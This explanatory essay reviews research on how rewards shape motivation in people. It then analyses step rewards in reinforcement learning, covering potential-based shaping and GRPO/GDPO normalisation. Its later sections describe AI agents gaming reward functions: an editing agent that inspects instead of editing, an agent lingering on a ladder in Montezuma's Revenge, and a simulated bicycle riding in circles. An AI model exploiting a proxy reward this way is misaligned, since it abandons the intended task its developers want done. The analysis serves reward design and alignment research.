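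The award also crowded out the internal motivation of some employees. *Hidden cost of motivating employees*, a university news item on the Olin Blog, quotes an explanation based on fairness, that the award upsets the status quo and makes internally motivated workers feel pushed aside. Someone who has been on time for years might resent a prize that treats punctuality as an achievement. An earlier paper on the same award, *The Dirty Laundry of Employee Award Programs* (Larkin, 2013), describes "significant spillover costs", so the harm was apparently not limited to attendance. But the setting was only quasi-experimental, and only one plant used the award, so anything else that changed there at the same time could have affected the results.

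Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2019), in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, ran a much stronger test, a randomised experiment with 15,329 participants in US schools. Some pupils heard in advance that they could earn an award for attendance, while others got a surprise award for past attendance. The announced awards did not improve attendance on average, and attendance fell once pupils could no longer earn them. The surprise awards also reduced later attendance, so the harm was to the rewarded step itself.

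The result for surprise awards is hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence, in which unexpected rewards had no detectable effect on free choice. Overjustification is an unlikely explanation, because pupils who did not know about the award could not have been attending to get it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that pupils took an unintended message from the awards. A pupil given a certificate for good attendance might, for example, conclude that she has been coming to school more than anyone expected. Attendance also differs from drawing with magic markers because many pupils go to school out of duty or habit rather than enjoyment.

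### Early rewards and progress markers

Step rewards usually arrive earlier than rewards for results, which may itself be an advantage. In *It's about time*, Woolley and Fishbach (2018) compared bonuses people got while working on a task with bonuses that came later. The early bonus made people more interested in the task than the delayed one did, and in one study more interested than people who got no bonus. People who received early bonuses also kept going after the bonuses stopped. Woolley and Fishbach think an immediate reward becomes mentally fused with the activity, making the activity itself feel more rewarding.

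This finding is the opposite of the average laboratory result for rewards given for engaging in a task, which suggests that timing may explain some of the variation between experiments. However, other researchers have pointed out that people may have mistaken enjoyment of the bonus for enjoyment of the task. The experiments also varied when people got a reward, not which part of the work earned it, so they provide little evidence about whether rewarding a badly chosen step would help.

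Dividing a long task into stages can also change how people work, even without extra pay. Researchers often cite Amir and Ariely (2008) for the worry that progress markers distract people from the final goal. An experiment described by Stanford's business school gives this worry some support. Researchers asked 158 undergraduates to collect points by writing about their dining experiences, and gave them either a series of sub-goals or one overall goal. Students with sub-goals wrote more when they were 30 percent of the way through, but those with the overall goal wrote more at 70 percent.

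One explanation is that the final goal feels out of reach at the start, so a nearer one helps. Later, the final goal is close enough to motivate people by itself, and another small target may seem trivial. If so, a constant reward for every step could help people early in a long task but hinder them near the end.

### When does paying for steps work?

The most plausible condition is that people do not know how to get the result but can easily carry out the step. The interviews in New York and the Indian providers' results both support this. But rewards for results sometimes work in schools. Fryer describes a Kenyan scheme that gave scholarships to sixth-grade girls who scored in the top 15 percent of their district. Girls' scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations, and boys' scores rose by 0.08 although boys could not win anything. The boys' gain suggests that teachers or classmates changed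 their behaviour, so pupils may not need to know how to raise their scores if people around them do.

A step also has to lead to the result in practice. Mohanan and colleagues mention another trial in India that encouraged birth attendants to follow a safety checklist. The attendants followed more of the recommended steps, but health did not significantly improve. Paying for quality as well as quantity may help. Fryer and colleagues cite a trial in Rwanda in which paying clinics for both improved care and some measures of child health. These results contrast sharply with those of the Congolese scheme, though the two countries' health systems differ in many ways.

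Pupils may be less likely to neglect other work when several steps are rewarded instead of one. Washington paid for five things and saw gains in reading and maths, while Houston paid for one and saw losses in other subjects. Fryer and colleagues draw this lesson, but they had not planned to test it, and the schemes also differed in the pupils' ages and in whether parents and teachers got money. A school district could test it properly by randomly assigning schools to reward either maths practice alone or practice in every subject.

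The attendance awards also suggest that step rewards are riskier for people who already do the step without them. They have little room to improve, and an award may change what they think their behaviour means. This fits the laundry study, but it is still a guess for the schools, because the average effects do not show which pupils began to attend less.

These conditions are reasonable starting points for designing a reward, but most of them rest on one or two comparisons between different places. Only two trials, one by Hirshleifer and one by Mohanan's team, randomly assigned people to rewards for steps or rewards for results in the same setting, and Mohanan's team could not randomly assign medical training. None of the trials compared people paid for results alone with people paid for both results and steps, the comparison Zhao and colleagues made with their trailer-editing agent.

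## Why might a reward reduce the behaviour it pays for?

The nursery children drew less once the prizes stopped, the festival workers signed up fewer visitors, and the weakest pupils in Houston fell behind in subjects that earned them nothing. These losses may have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. If a prize felt like pressure, a teacher could present the next one differently, but that would not help if the prize had taken time away from science. Psychologists and economists have four main explanations and several simpler ones. Most of them fit the famous experiments about equally well, so telling them apart requires experiments in which their predictions differ.

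### Feeling controlled

In their cognitive evaluation theory, Deci and Ryan assume that people need to feel competent and to feel autonomous, meaning that they act by their own choice. In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (1987), they distinguish events that promote choice from events that pressure people towards a particular outcome. A reward can do both. It has a controlling side, because to get it people must do what the giver wants, and often an informational side, because getting it shows them they did well.

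If the controlling side of a reward is stronger, people come to feel they are working because of the reward. The task then satisfies their need for autonomy less, so they enjoy it less and choose it less often when the reward is gone. If the informational side is stronger, their interest should stay the same or grow. Gagne and Deci (2005), in *Self determination theory & work motivation*, add that good news about performance helps when people feel responsible for their success. Bad news that makes them feel incompetent reduces every kind of motivation, including willingness to work for a reward, which fits the discouragement Fryer's team suspected among the weakest pupils in Houston.

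The theory predicts that the same reward will do more harm when the giver presents it as pressure. Ryan, Mims and Koestner tested this in 1983 by keeping the reward constant and randomly varying the wording. Students who heard the controlling wording later spent less free time on the puzzles than students who heard the informational wording. The few studies on the tone of praise found much the same. Researchers should also ask people how pressured they feel before measuring free choice, because it is too easy to decide that a reward was controlling after seeing that it reduced interest.

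### Inferring a lack of interest

Overjustification comes from the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people partly work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they did and why they might have done it. Suppose a child remembers drawing pictures and being promised a ribbon for them. The ribbon is enough to explain the drawing, so she concludes that she wasn't doing it for fun, and next time she picks something else to do. This explanation does not require a need for autonomy.

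This can happen only if the child knows about the ribbon while she is drawing. A bigger prize should do more damage because it is a more convincing reason to draw, and the damage should last until something changes her mind. She should also say that she likes drawing less, but the evidence for this is rather poor. In the 1999 review by Deci's group, tangible rewards barely changed reported interest.

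The contrast between expected and unexpected rewards fits explanations based on autonomy or on what an offer reveals just as well as it fits overjustification. A child who has not heard about a ribbon cannot feel pressured by it while she draws, or take it beforehand as a sign that drawing must be dull. The contrast is therefore not proof of overjustification, though people often cite it as such.

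Comparisons of praise with money have a similar problem, because experimenters usually promise money in advance, whereas praise tends to come as a surprise. The better results for praise may partly reflect that surprise. A cleaner experiment would have four groups: promised money, surprise money, promised praise and surprise praise. The evidence on tone does favour the autonomy explanation, because praise that pressured people reduced their motivation without giving them much of an outside reason to do the task.

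### What the offer reveals about the work

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, show that a reward can backfire even on a fully rational person. They assume that the employer knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the job is. In a simple version of their model, the worker makes an effort if

$$\theta (V + b) \ge E[c \mid \sigma, b]$$

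Here $\theta$ is the chance that effort succeeds, $V$ is what success is worth to the worker, and $b$ is a bonus for success. The right-hand side is the worker's best estimate of the effort's cost, $c$, given what she already knows, $\sigma$, and the size of the bonus. The bonus appears on both sides because it makes success more valuable but may also lead her to expect a harder job, since an employer has little reason to pay extra for easy work.

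Suppose a worker is certain to succeed, values success at 10, and rates the effort at 8 on the same scale. She works without a bonus. If the employer offers a bonus of 3, she takes it as a warning and raises her estimate of the effort to 14. The job with the bonus is worth only 13 to her, so she turns it down. A bonus of 6 might raise her estimate further, to 15, but the job would then be worth 16 and she would accept. If the bonus later stops and she still rates the effort at 15, she quits, although she would have done the job if no bonus had ever been offered.

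In the full model, employers foresee how workers will interpret a bonus, so they don't choose one that reduces effort. Bigger bonuses therefore increase effort while they last, though by less than they would if workers didn't take them as bad news, and the harm comes later. Effort falls immediately, as with the offer of 3, only if the employer misjudges the worker's reaction.

People may not foresee that a reward can reduce the behaviour it pays for. Murayama, Kitagami and colleagues (2016), in *People's naiveté about how extrinsic rewards influence intrinsic motivation*, described the 2010 stopwatch experiment to 259 Japanese students and 130 American adults, and asked whether the paid players would later play more or less in their free time than unpaid players. The paid players had played less, but 56 percent of the students and 69 percent of the American adults predicted that they would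 play more. Those who made this mistake were also more confident than those who predicted correctly.

If a reward does harm through what it signals, the harm should disappear when people learn nothing new from the offer. An experimenter could test this by telling people that a lottery decided who would get a bonus. Any remaining harm would need another explanation, such as the bonus feeling controlling or serving as an excuse. Signalling should also matter less when people already know the task. The nursery children knew what it was like to draw with the markers, so they could not have learned much about the activity from the offer of a ribbon. Signalling seems a more promising explanation for the effect of the school attendance awards, which sent an unintended message.

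### Moving effort to what pays

Effort substitution can happen without any change in how people feel about the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) made the standard argument in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. A teacher is supposed to teach basic skills, which are easy to test, and also encourage curiosity, which is harder to test. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on curiosity, however much she values it.

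The earlier model of effort needs only a second task to show this. Suppose a worker puts effort $e_1$ into a task the employer can measure and $e_2$ into one the employer can't, and chooses them to maximise

$$(s_1 + p)e_1 + s_2 e_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) - \gamma e_1 e_2$$

As before, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the non-monetary rewards from each unit of effort, and $p$ is the piece rate. The last term is important because, when $\gamma$ is above zero, effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, for instance because both must be done in the same afternoon.

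Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ both be 6 and $\gamma$ be 0.5. Without a piece rate, the worker puts 4 units of effort into each task. A piece rate of 3 raises effort on the measured task to 8 and cuts effort on the unmeasured one to 2. The worker still cares about both tasks as much as before, and total effort rises from 8 to 10. But if a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much to the employer as a unit of measured work, the total value of the work falls from 16 to 14, before subtracting the worker's pay. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

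If competition between tasks is the only cause, the loss should be limited to work that competes with the rewarded task, and it should reverse when the pay stops. An experiment to test this would measure both tasks and randomly vary whether they compete, for example by giving some people a separate hour for each.

Existing studies support the first prediction better than the second. Children in Greene's mathematics classrooms nearly abandoned the games that earned no credit. But after the rewards ended, they spent less time on the rewarded games than they had at the start, whereas in the model, removing the piece rate returns effort to exactly 4 and 4. The losses in Houston also outlasted the payments. Shifting effort may have started the problem there, but something else must have kept it going.

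### Learning, contrast, fatigue and distraction

The remaining explanations are simpler, and most predict effects that soon pass. Behaviourists use the term *extinction* when a response fades because its reward has stopped. A pupil who has learned that reading earns money reads less once the payments stop. She should only return to her original level, so this is not crowding out.

*Contrast* can make someone do fewer puzzles for a while than she did before she was ever paid. After a week of earning a dollar per puzzle, she may see an unpaid puzzle as a bad deal. The drop should be larger after a generous reward and fade as she gets used to working without pay. *Fatigue* depends on how much work she did, not how much she earned, and should go away with rest.

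*Distraction* occurs while the reward is on offer. Thinking about the money takes people's attention away from the task, so they make more mistakes. These extra mistakes should stop when the reward does. To isolate distraction, an experimenter could pay two groups the same amount but remind only one of them about the money during the task.

### The first few minutes after pay stops

Free-choice experiments on adults usually measure a single period right after the reward, which makes it hard to tell a brief dip from a lasting loss. Indranil Goswami and Oleg Urminsky avoided this problem by recording people's choices one at a time. *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (Goswami, 2016) describes the experiments more fully than their 2017 article does.

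Workers on an online job platform made 30 choices between a short maths problem and a video clip, each lasting 30 seconds. The first eight choices were unpaid for everyone. Some people then learned that they would earn 5 cents for each correct maths answer during the next ten choices only. The last twelve were again unpaid. In a pre-test, people had rated both activities as fairly interesting.

In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose maths 88 percent of the time during the payment period, compared with 61 percent for the unpaid group. On the first choice after payments ended, 53 percent of the paid group chose maths, compared with 72 percent of the unpaid group. But over all twelve final choices, the two groups chose maths almost equally often, at 66 and 65 percent.

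Pooling ten studies with 1,098 people showed more clearly that the dip lasted about three choices, or 90 seconds. After that, the paid group chose maths slightly more often than it had at the start. At the end, it also reported a little more interest in the maths than the unpaid group did. Pay had no effect on how accurately people solved the problems, so it does not seem to have distracted them.

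Goswami's explanation is that people try to balance effort and leisure. Someone who has just worked harder than usual for money feels entitled to a few videos, then goes back to normal. The festival workers may be another example, if they felt they had done their share for the day. Later experiments varied what happened during or just after the paid round. The table shows how many people chose the target task on their first free choice afterwards. The target was maths, except in the row where people earned money for watching and rating videos.

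| Experiment | Condition | Paid group | Unpaid group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | None | 58% | 63% |
| | 90 seconds of easy activities | 66% | 63% |
| | 90 seconds of activities with choices to make | 48% | 63% |
| Amount | 1 cent | 45% | 56% |
| | 5 cents | 45% | 56% |
| | 50 cents | 63% | 56% |
| Paid task | Maths | 26% | 47% |
| | Videos | 61% | 61% |
| Set workload | 6 maths problems out of 10 | 51% | 57% |
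| | 9 maths problems out of 10 | 41% | 42% |

Several of these gaps could be chance on their own, and Goswami relies mainly on a statistical model that uses all the later choices. In that model, there was a dip without a break but none after an easy break. Giving people choices during the break did not help, although choices should restore a sense of autonomy.

The results for different amounts are hard to reconcile with several theories. If rewards do harm by feeling controlling, by providing a sufficient reason or through contrast, 50 cents should have been worse than 5. Yet the 50-cent group showed no dip and later chose maths more often than it had at the start. Simple fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because this group did more maths in the paid round than the 1-cent group did. However, the researchers told the 50-cent group that earlier participants had earned only 5 cents,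 which may have made them feel lucky or grateful. The experiment therefore did not separate the effect of a high rate from the effect of a surprisingly generous one.

The experiment on workload does not settle what causes the dip. The computer decided how many maths problems each person did in the middle round, so paid and unpaid people worked equally hard, and the two groups' later choices hardly differed. People who had to do more maths later chose it less often, whether or not they had earned money. Goswami takes this as evidence that extra effort causes the dip, and that linking money to a task does no harm by itself. But having a computer assign the tasks also reduces everyone's autonomy and gives them an outside reason for doing the maths. Cognitive evaluation theory and overjustification could therefore also predict little difference between paid and unpaid people.

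A brief dip in motivation can have lasting consequences if people make a decision during it. In another experiment, participants chose once, straight after the paid round, which activity they would do for the whole final round. Only 43 percent of the paid group chose maths, compared with 60 percent of the unpaid group, although this difference just missed significance. When paid participants had a 90-second break first, 64 percent chose maths. Similarly, a student who puts down a puzzle and opens a magazine during an ordinary free-choice period might not pick the puzzle up again. Some of the undermining effect measured in adults may therefore be a short dip that looks larger because people chose during it.

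That cannot explain the losses among children, which lasted at least a week in the nursery, in Greene's classrooms and in the pooled studies. The evidence suggests that small payments to adults often cause a brief dip, while expected prizes can have longer effects on children. Nobody seems to have tracked children's individual choices for long enough to check whether the difference comes from age, the activity or the kind of reward.

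### Evidence from brain scans

Brain scans might show whether a reward has changed how people value a task. In their 2010 stopwatch experiment, Murayama and colleagues scanned 28 adults who were trying to stop the watch at exactly five seconds. One group earned 200 yen for each success, and the other earned nothing for its performance. Both groups later played again with no money on offer, and the researchers compared brain responses to success and failure.

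While money was available, success produced a stronger response in the paid group than in the unpaid group in the anterior striatum and midbrain, two areas involved in processing rewards. After the payments stopped, the response was weaker in the paid group. A region at the front of the brain linked to pursuing goals showed the same reversal when people learned that the stopwatch game was coming next. This pattern matched the groups' behaviour, since the paid group played the game less in their free time.

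Murayama's team interpreted this as a loss of intrinsic motivation. However, success in the game had just gone from being worth 200 yen to nothing, and that contrast could have weakened the response without any loss of autonomy.

Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, gave 64 people three rounds of picture puzzles. In the second round, one group earned €1 per correct answer, another got praise on the screen, and a control group got neither. Money again increased the response to success in the striatum and midbrain during the paid round. But the paid group's response did not fall below the control group's afterwards, even when the researchers lowered the threshold for detecting a difference. The praised group had a stronger response than the control group after the praise ended, though it did not clearly solve more puzzles.

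Albrecht's team gave everyone a 10 to 15-minute break before the final round so that tiredness wouldn't affect the results. If Goswami is right about adults, a break that long would also have removed the dip. The team, too, had doubts about whether their puzzles were interesting enough, although people rated them as fun.

Ayabe's *Beyond the Undermining Effect* used the stopwatch game again, with 54 people in three groups. One group got 200 yen for each success, one got applause and one got nothing. The study compared the brain's response to the game with its response to a dull version in which the watch stopped by itself. Between the first session and the second, which had no rewards, the response fell in the group that had never been rewarded but did not fall in the other two. This counts against the contrast explanation as well as the loss-of-value one, since the paid group had also lost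 its 200 yen.

The changes in behaviour did not match the brain scans. The paid group played the game an estimated 1.8 fewer times in its free time after the second session than after the first. But the unrewarded group's play also fell, by about 1.2, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Changes in the brain response did not predict changes in play, and enjoyment, as measured by questionnaire, fell in the two rewarded groups, the opposite of what the scans showed. Ayabe argues that liking an activity and wanting to do it are separate processes that a reward can affect differently. That is possible, but with 18 people per group it is hard to tell this explanation from noise in the measures.

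It is also unclear what intrinsic motivation should look like on a brain scan. *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* (Marsden, Ma and colleagues, 2014) found that people who spent more free time on a task had weaker responses in some regions, mostly ones involved in regulating thoughts and feelings. For now, experiments that vary the wording, timing or information in an offer are better than scans for choosing between the explanations.

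### What each explanation requires

The explanations rest on very different assumptions about the person, from a need for autonomy to simply having limited time. They also apply to different kinds of loss.

| Explanation | What it requires of the person | Which losses it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Need for autonomy | A need to act by choice, and a sense of being under pressure | Less of the activity after the reward ends; possibly worse work during it |
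| Self-attribution | Beliefs about their own interests that they revise by looking back at what they did | Less of the activity after the reward ends |
| Signalling | Uncertainty about the task or their ability, and a belief that the employer knows more | Less of the activity after the reward ends; also during it if the employer misjudges the offer |
| Effort substitution | Limited time or effort, and a response to pay | Losses in unrewarded work; a worse overall result during the reward if that work matters |
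| Extinction | A learned link between the activity and the reward | None, since behaviour only returns to its original level |
| Contrast | A memory of the earlier payoff | A temporary drop after the reward ends |
| Fatigue or effort balancing | Tiredness, or a wish for leisure after extra work | A temporary drop after the reward ends |
| Distraction | Limited attention | Worse performance during the reward |

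## When can step rewards change what an agent learns to do?

The developers of an AI agent write both its rewards and the rule that updates it, so they can often calculate what an added reward will do. The added reward may change the goal, so that the policy with the highest total reward no longer does the intended task. Or it may leave the goal intact but disrupt learning, so that training never finds the best policy. Lowering the added reward can fix a changed goal, but it may not fix disrupted learning.

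### When skipping the task pays better

The total reward for an attempt of $T$ turns is

$$R = o + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $o$ is the score for the final result, $r_t$ is the score for turn $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developers give to the step scores.

Suppose a film-editing agent has 20 turns. The edit takes 10 turns, which earn no step reward, and finishing it earns a reward of 1. Each inspection of the footage earns a weighted step reward of $r$. An agent that inspects on every turn earns $20r$. An agent that does the edit and spends its other 10 turns inspecting earns $10r + 1$.

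| Reward per inspection | Inspecting throughout | Doing the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

When $r$ exceeds 0.1, the best policy for the combined reward never starts the edit, so the outcome score drops from 1 to 0. Better training will only make the agent avoid the edit more reliably. The same arithmetic applies to effort substitution in people, with hours in place of turns.

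The threshold depends on how much unrewarded work the task needs, not on the time limit. With 100 turns, the agent compares $100r$ with $90r + 1$, so the threshold is still 0.1. If the edit took 50 turns, an inspection reward of just over 0.02 would be enough to displace it. This is a problem because developers most want step rewards for long tasks. Difficulty lowers the threshold too. If even the best attempt at the edit succeeds only half the time, the edit is worth 0.5 on average and the threshold falls to 0.05.

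One remedy is to cap the number of rewarded inspections. If only the first three earn a reward, an agent that never edits earns $3r$ and one that edits earns $3r + 1$, so editing earns more whatever $r$ is. But the developers then have to know roughly how many inspections are useful, and an agent could still waste its other turns on something else that is rewarded.

Published reward functions contain mistakes of this kind. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, report a check of nine reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashed halfway than to a car that stayed safely parked. In a simplified version, the car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash, so four stretches and a crash earn 3 while staying parked earns 0. The check shows that the designers had not put progress and safety on a comparable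 scale. It doesn't show that cars trained on these rewards would learn to crash, since a completed drive might score even higher. Knox's team also examined some papers in full, and none of the eight that rewarded intermediate behaviour used a recognised method for keeping such rewards from changing the goal.

### Step rewards that cancel out

The best-known method comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developers assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ the agent can be in. It might represent how close the agent is to finishing. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

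$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. With no discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and the agent simply earns the change in potential.

Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to very little:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

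The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so the potentials of all states between the start and the end cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did in between. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, which cannot change which policy is best.

The result also holds for individual decisions, as the proof in Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in that state, so the best action remains the best. Because the relation holds for any policy, a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

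The agent has to lose potential as well as gain it, or it can collect reward by going back and forth. In Klassen's example, a bicycle gets −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 by going forward and back, and can repeat this forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, a step back also loses that 3, and the round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything. Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake when they trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

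The same fix works for the film editor. The potential is 0.15 times the number of inspections so far, with no discounting, and the end of the attempt counts as one last transition to a state with a potential of zero. An agent that only inspects, 20 times, collects 3 along the way and loses 3 at the end, so its total is 0. An agent that makes the edit and inspects 10 times collects 1.5, loses 1.5 and keeps the reward of 1 for the edit. Editing earns 1 more, the same margin as with no step reward.

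If the developers forget the deduction at the end, the totals are 3 for inspecting and 2.5 for editing, which is the original problem again. When attempts can end in several ways, such as success, failure or running out of turns, the potential has to be the same at every ending, or the agent will prefer the endings where it is higher. With discounting, even equal potentials can distort the comparison, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on how long the attempt lasted. Setting the final potential to zero avoids both problems.

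The potential must also depend only on the state, and the rewards must add up to a definite total. For the case without discounting, Klassen's version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state where rewards stop. An AI judge that scores each turn for quality will not normally meet the theorem's conditions, because nothing later subtracts the points the agent earned for a good turn.

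The potential in the editing example is harmless but unhelpful, since it rewards inspections and later takes that reward away. A much better potential would be the best outcome the agent can still achieve, which is 1 while enough turns remain to finish the edit and 0 otherwise. If the agent only inspects, its eleventh inspection leaves nine turns for ten turns of work, and it immediately loses 1. The penalty comes at the moment of the mistake instead of nine turns later, and editing still earns 1 more than inspecting. But calculating this potential requires knowing which positions the agent can still succeed from, and a developer who knew that would already have solved much of the problem.

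Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any step reward of another form might make a worse policy optimal. The exception is rescaling the whole reward, which doesn't change which policy is optimal. Step rewards of another form can still be harmless in a particular task. In the example, editing remains the best policy with a reward of 0.05 per inspection, even though that reward breaks the rule. But the developer has to check the numbers for each task, because a reward that is safe in one may not be safe in the next.

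The theorem guarantees that the ranking of policies stays the same, but not that training will find the best one. Knox points out that people often overlook its assumptions, including that the agent learns a separate entry for each state. A language model uses the same network for every state, so an update after one turn also changes what the model does in other states. Step rewards may therefore still change the direction of training, even if they cancel out over an attempt.

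### Paying for means as if they were ends

An agent can inspect footage repeatedly but finish the edit only once. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm such repetition can do when a reward function treats a useful step as slightly valuable in itself. Its example is an agent that moves among three states indefinitely and is judged by its average reward per step. The ordinary state gives a reward of 0 and usually takes a long time to leave. It leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the ordinary state.

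Suppose $M$ is 100 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the developers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, a full round appears to earn 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward goes to the intermediate state and stays there, where its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible in this environment. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same result.

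Marklund and colleagues define the mistake through the value of a state, $V^*(s)$, which measures how good the agent's future prospects are from there if it acts as well as possible. A mistaken reward $\hat r$ confuses means with ends to degree $\beta$ if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$ is above 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$, with $c$ above zero, only rescale or shift the reward. The intermediate state has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away, so even a small $\beta$ makes it look better than it is. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, the best policy for the mistaken reward has the worst possible true average once $M$ is large enough and the ordinary state is slow enough to leave.

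In a given environment, a small enough degree of confusion leaves the best policy unchanged, just as an inspection reward below 0.1 does for the film editor. But the proof shows that no degree of confusion is safe in every environment. It covers only the three-state example, although Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely reach high rewards but can easily linger in promising states that give little reward.

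Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and others trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using a reward function learned from human feedback. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when it moved up the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung and never got the key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could earn the reward for the goal only once, but it could keep collecting reward on the ladder. The case supports this mechanism, but a learned reward can be wrong in several ways at once. In another game, an agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to make the catch. It sometimes jumped but missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a reward for almost catching the suspect and treat as a separate problem.

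Human feedback can produce this confusion even if people answer sensibly. In a common method, people choose the better of two short clips of an agent, and the reward is learned as if they judged only what happens in the clips. But someone who sees an agent reach the ladder may prefer that clip because of what the agent can do next. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way between single moves, with unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. A judge that rates an agent's turns as helpful or harmful could make a similar mistake by repeatedly giving credit for being in a good position.

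The shaping theorem suggests that it is better to reward *changes* in value. An agent waiting beside the goal has good prospects at every step, so it would keep collecting a reward equal to its value, but it would get nothing from a reward for changes in value because its prospects aren't improving. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical paper on training reasoning models, proves a related result that a policy's own advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average, can serve as an optimal process reward.

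Step rewards of the right form can still fail if the estimates behind them are poor. Marklund and colleagues mention experiments by Knox and others in which agents did badly when trained on learned approximations of the best policy's advantage, even though the exact advantage would have preserved the goal. A developer who replaces step-by-step praise with estimates of progress therefore removes one source of error but may still have others.

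### What normalising does to two rewards

Even if the policy that maximises the combined reward is the right one, training converts that reward into advantages before using it to update the agent. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the trailer agent's method, these advantages depend on how each attempt compares with its group. Developers using two kinds of reward can add the scores before this calculation, or normalise them separately and add the results. This choice can determine whether training reinforces successful or failed attempts.

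Take four attempts with outcome scores of (1, 0, 1, 0) and total step scores of (0, 4, 0, 4). The two successful attempts earned no step reward, and the two failures earned plenty. Adding the scores gives (1, 4, 1, 4), with a mean of 2.5 and a sample standard deviation of 1.73. Each success gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 2.5}{1.73} = -0.87$$

and each failure gets +0.87, so the update makes the successful attempts less likely.

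Halving the weight of the step scores leaves the advantages unchanged. The totals become (1, 2, 1, 2), and dividing by the smaller standard deviation again gives −0.87 for the successes. At a weight of 0.25, the totals are equal and all the advantages are zero. Just below that weight, the successes get +0.87. A developer who tries several weights could easily see no improvement for a long time and then a complete reversal.

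Normalising separately gives a smoother result. The successes get +0.87 for the outcome and −0.87 for the steps. With a step weight of 0.5, the sum is

$$0.87 - 0.5 \times 0.87 = +0.43$$

and the failures get −0.43. Training now moves in the right direction, at half the strength it would have with the outcome alone. Zhao and colleagues used this kind of separate normalisation, although they compared step scores turn by turn rather than as totals.

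Separate normalisation also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the step reward. Step totals of (0, 0.04, 0, 0.04) would have produced the same advantages as (0, 4, 0, 4). If a judge's scores differ only through noise, normalising scales that noise up as if it were a real difference. A developer who rewards each inspection with 0.05 to stay below the 0.1 threshold gets the same update as one who rewards it with 5. The step reward's influence depends instead on the weight applied after normalising.

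The shaping theorem's guarantee also fails under this treatment. If a developer adds up potential-based step rewards over each attempt, every attempt at the same task gets the same extra $-\Phi(s_0)$, and subtracting the group average removes it, so the step rewards have no effect. If each turn instead gets its own normalised score, as in the trailer experiment, an early inspection receives credit on the turn it happens, but the deduction that should cancel this credit counts only against the final turn. The agent can then learn to inspect because no penalty for inspecting offsets the early credit. The guarantee would hold only if each action's advantage included the step rewards that come later, without rescaling them turn by turn.

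Adding rewards before normalising them also hides how much better one attempt was than another, a drawback that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied in *GDPO*. Suppose an agent makes two attempts at a task with two rewards worth one point each, and the worse attempt earns neither. GRPO gives the better attempt an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the better attempt gets 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then normalises the sums across the whole batch of tasks so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

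Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is not a reliable alternative. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The model learned to make correct calls during training but never learned the format. In testing, 0 percent of its answers followed the format, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO and 81 percent under GDPO. This is probably because the correctness score ran from −3 to 3 while the format score was 0 or 1, so differences in correctness outweighed differences in format.

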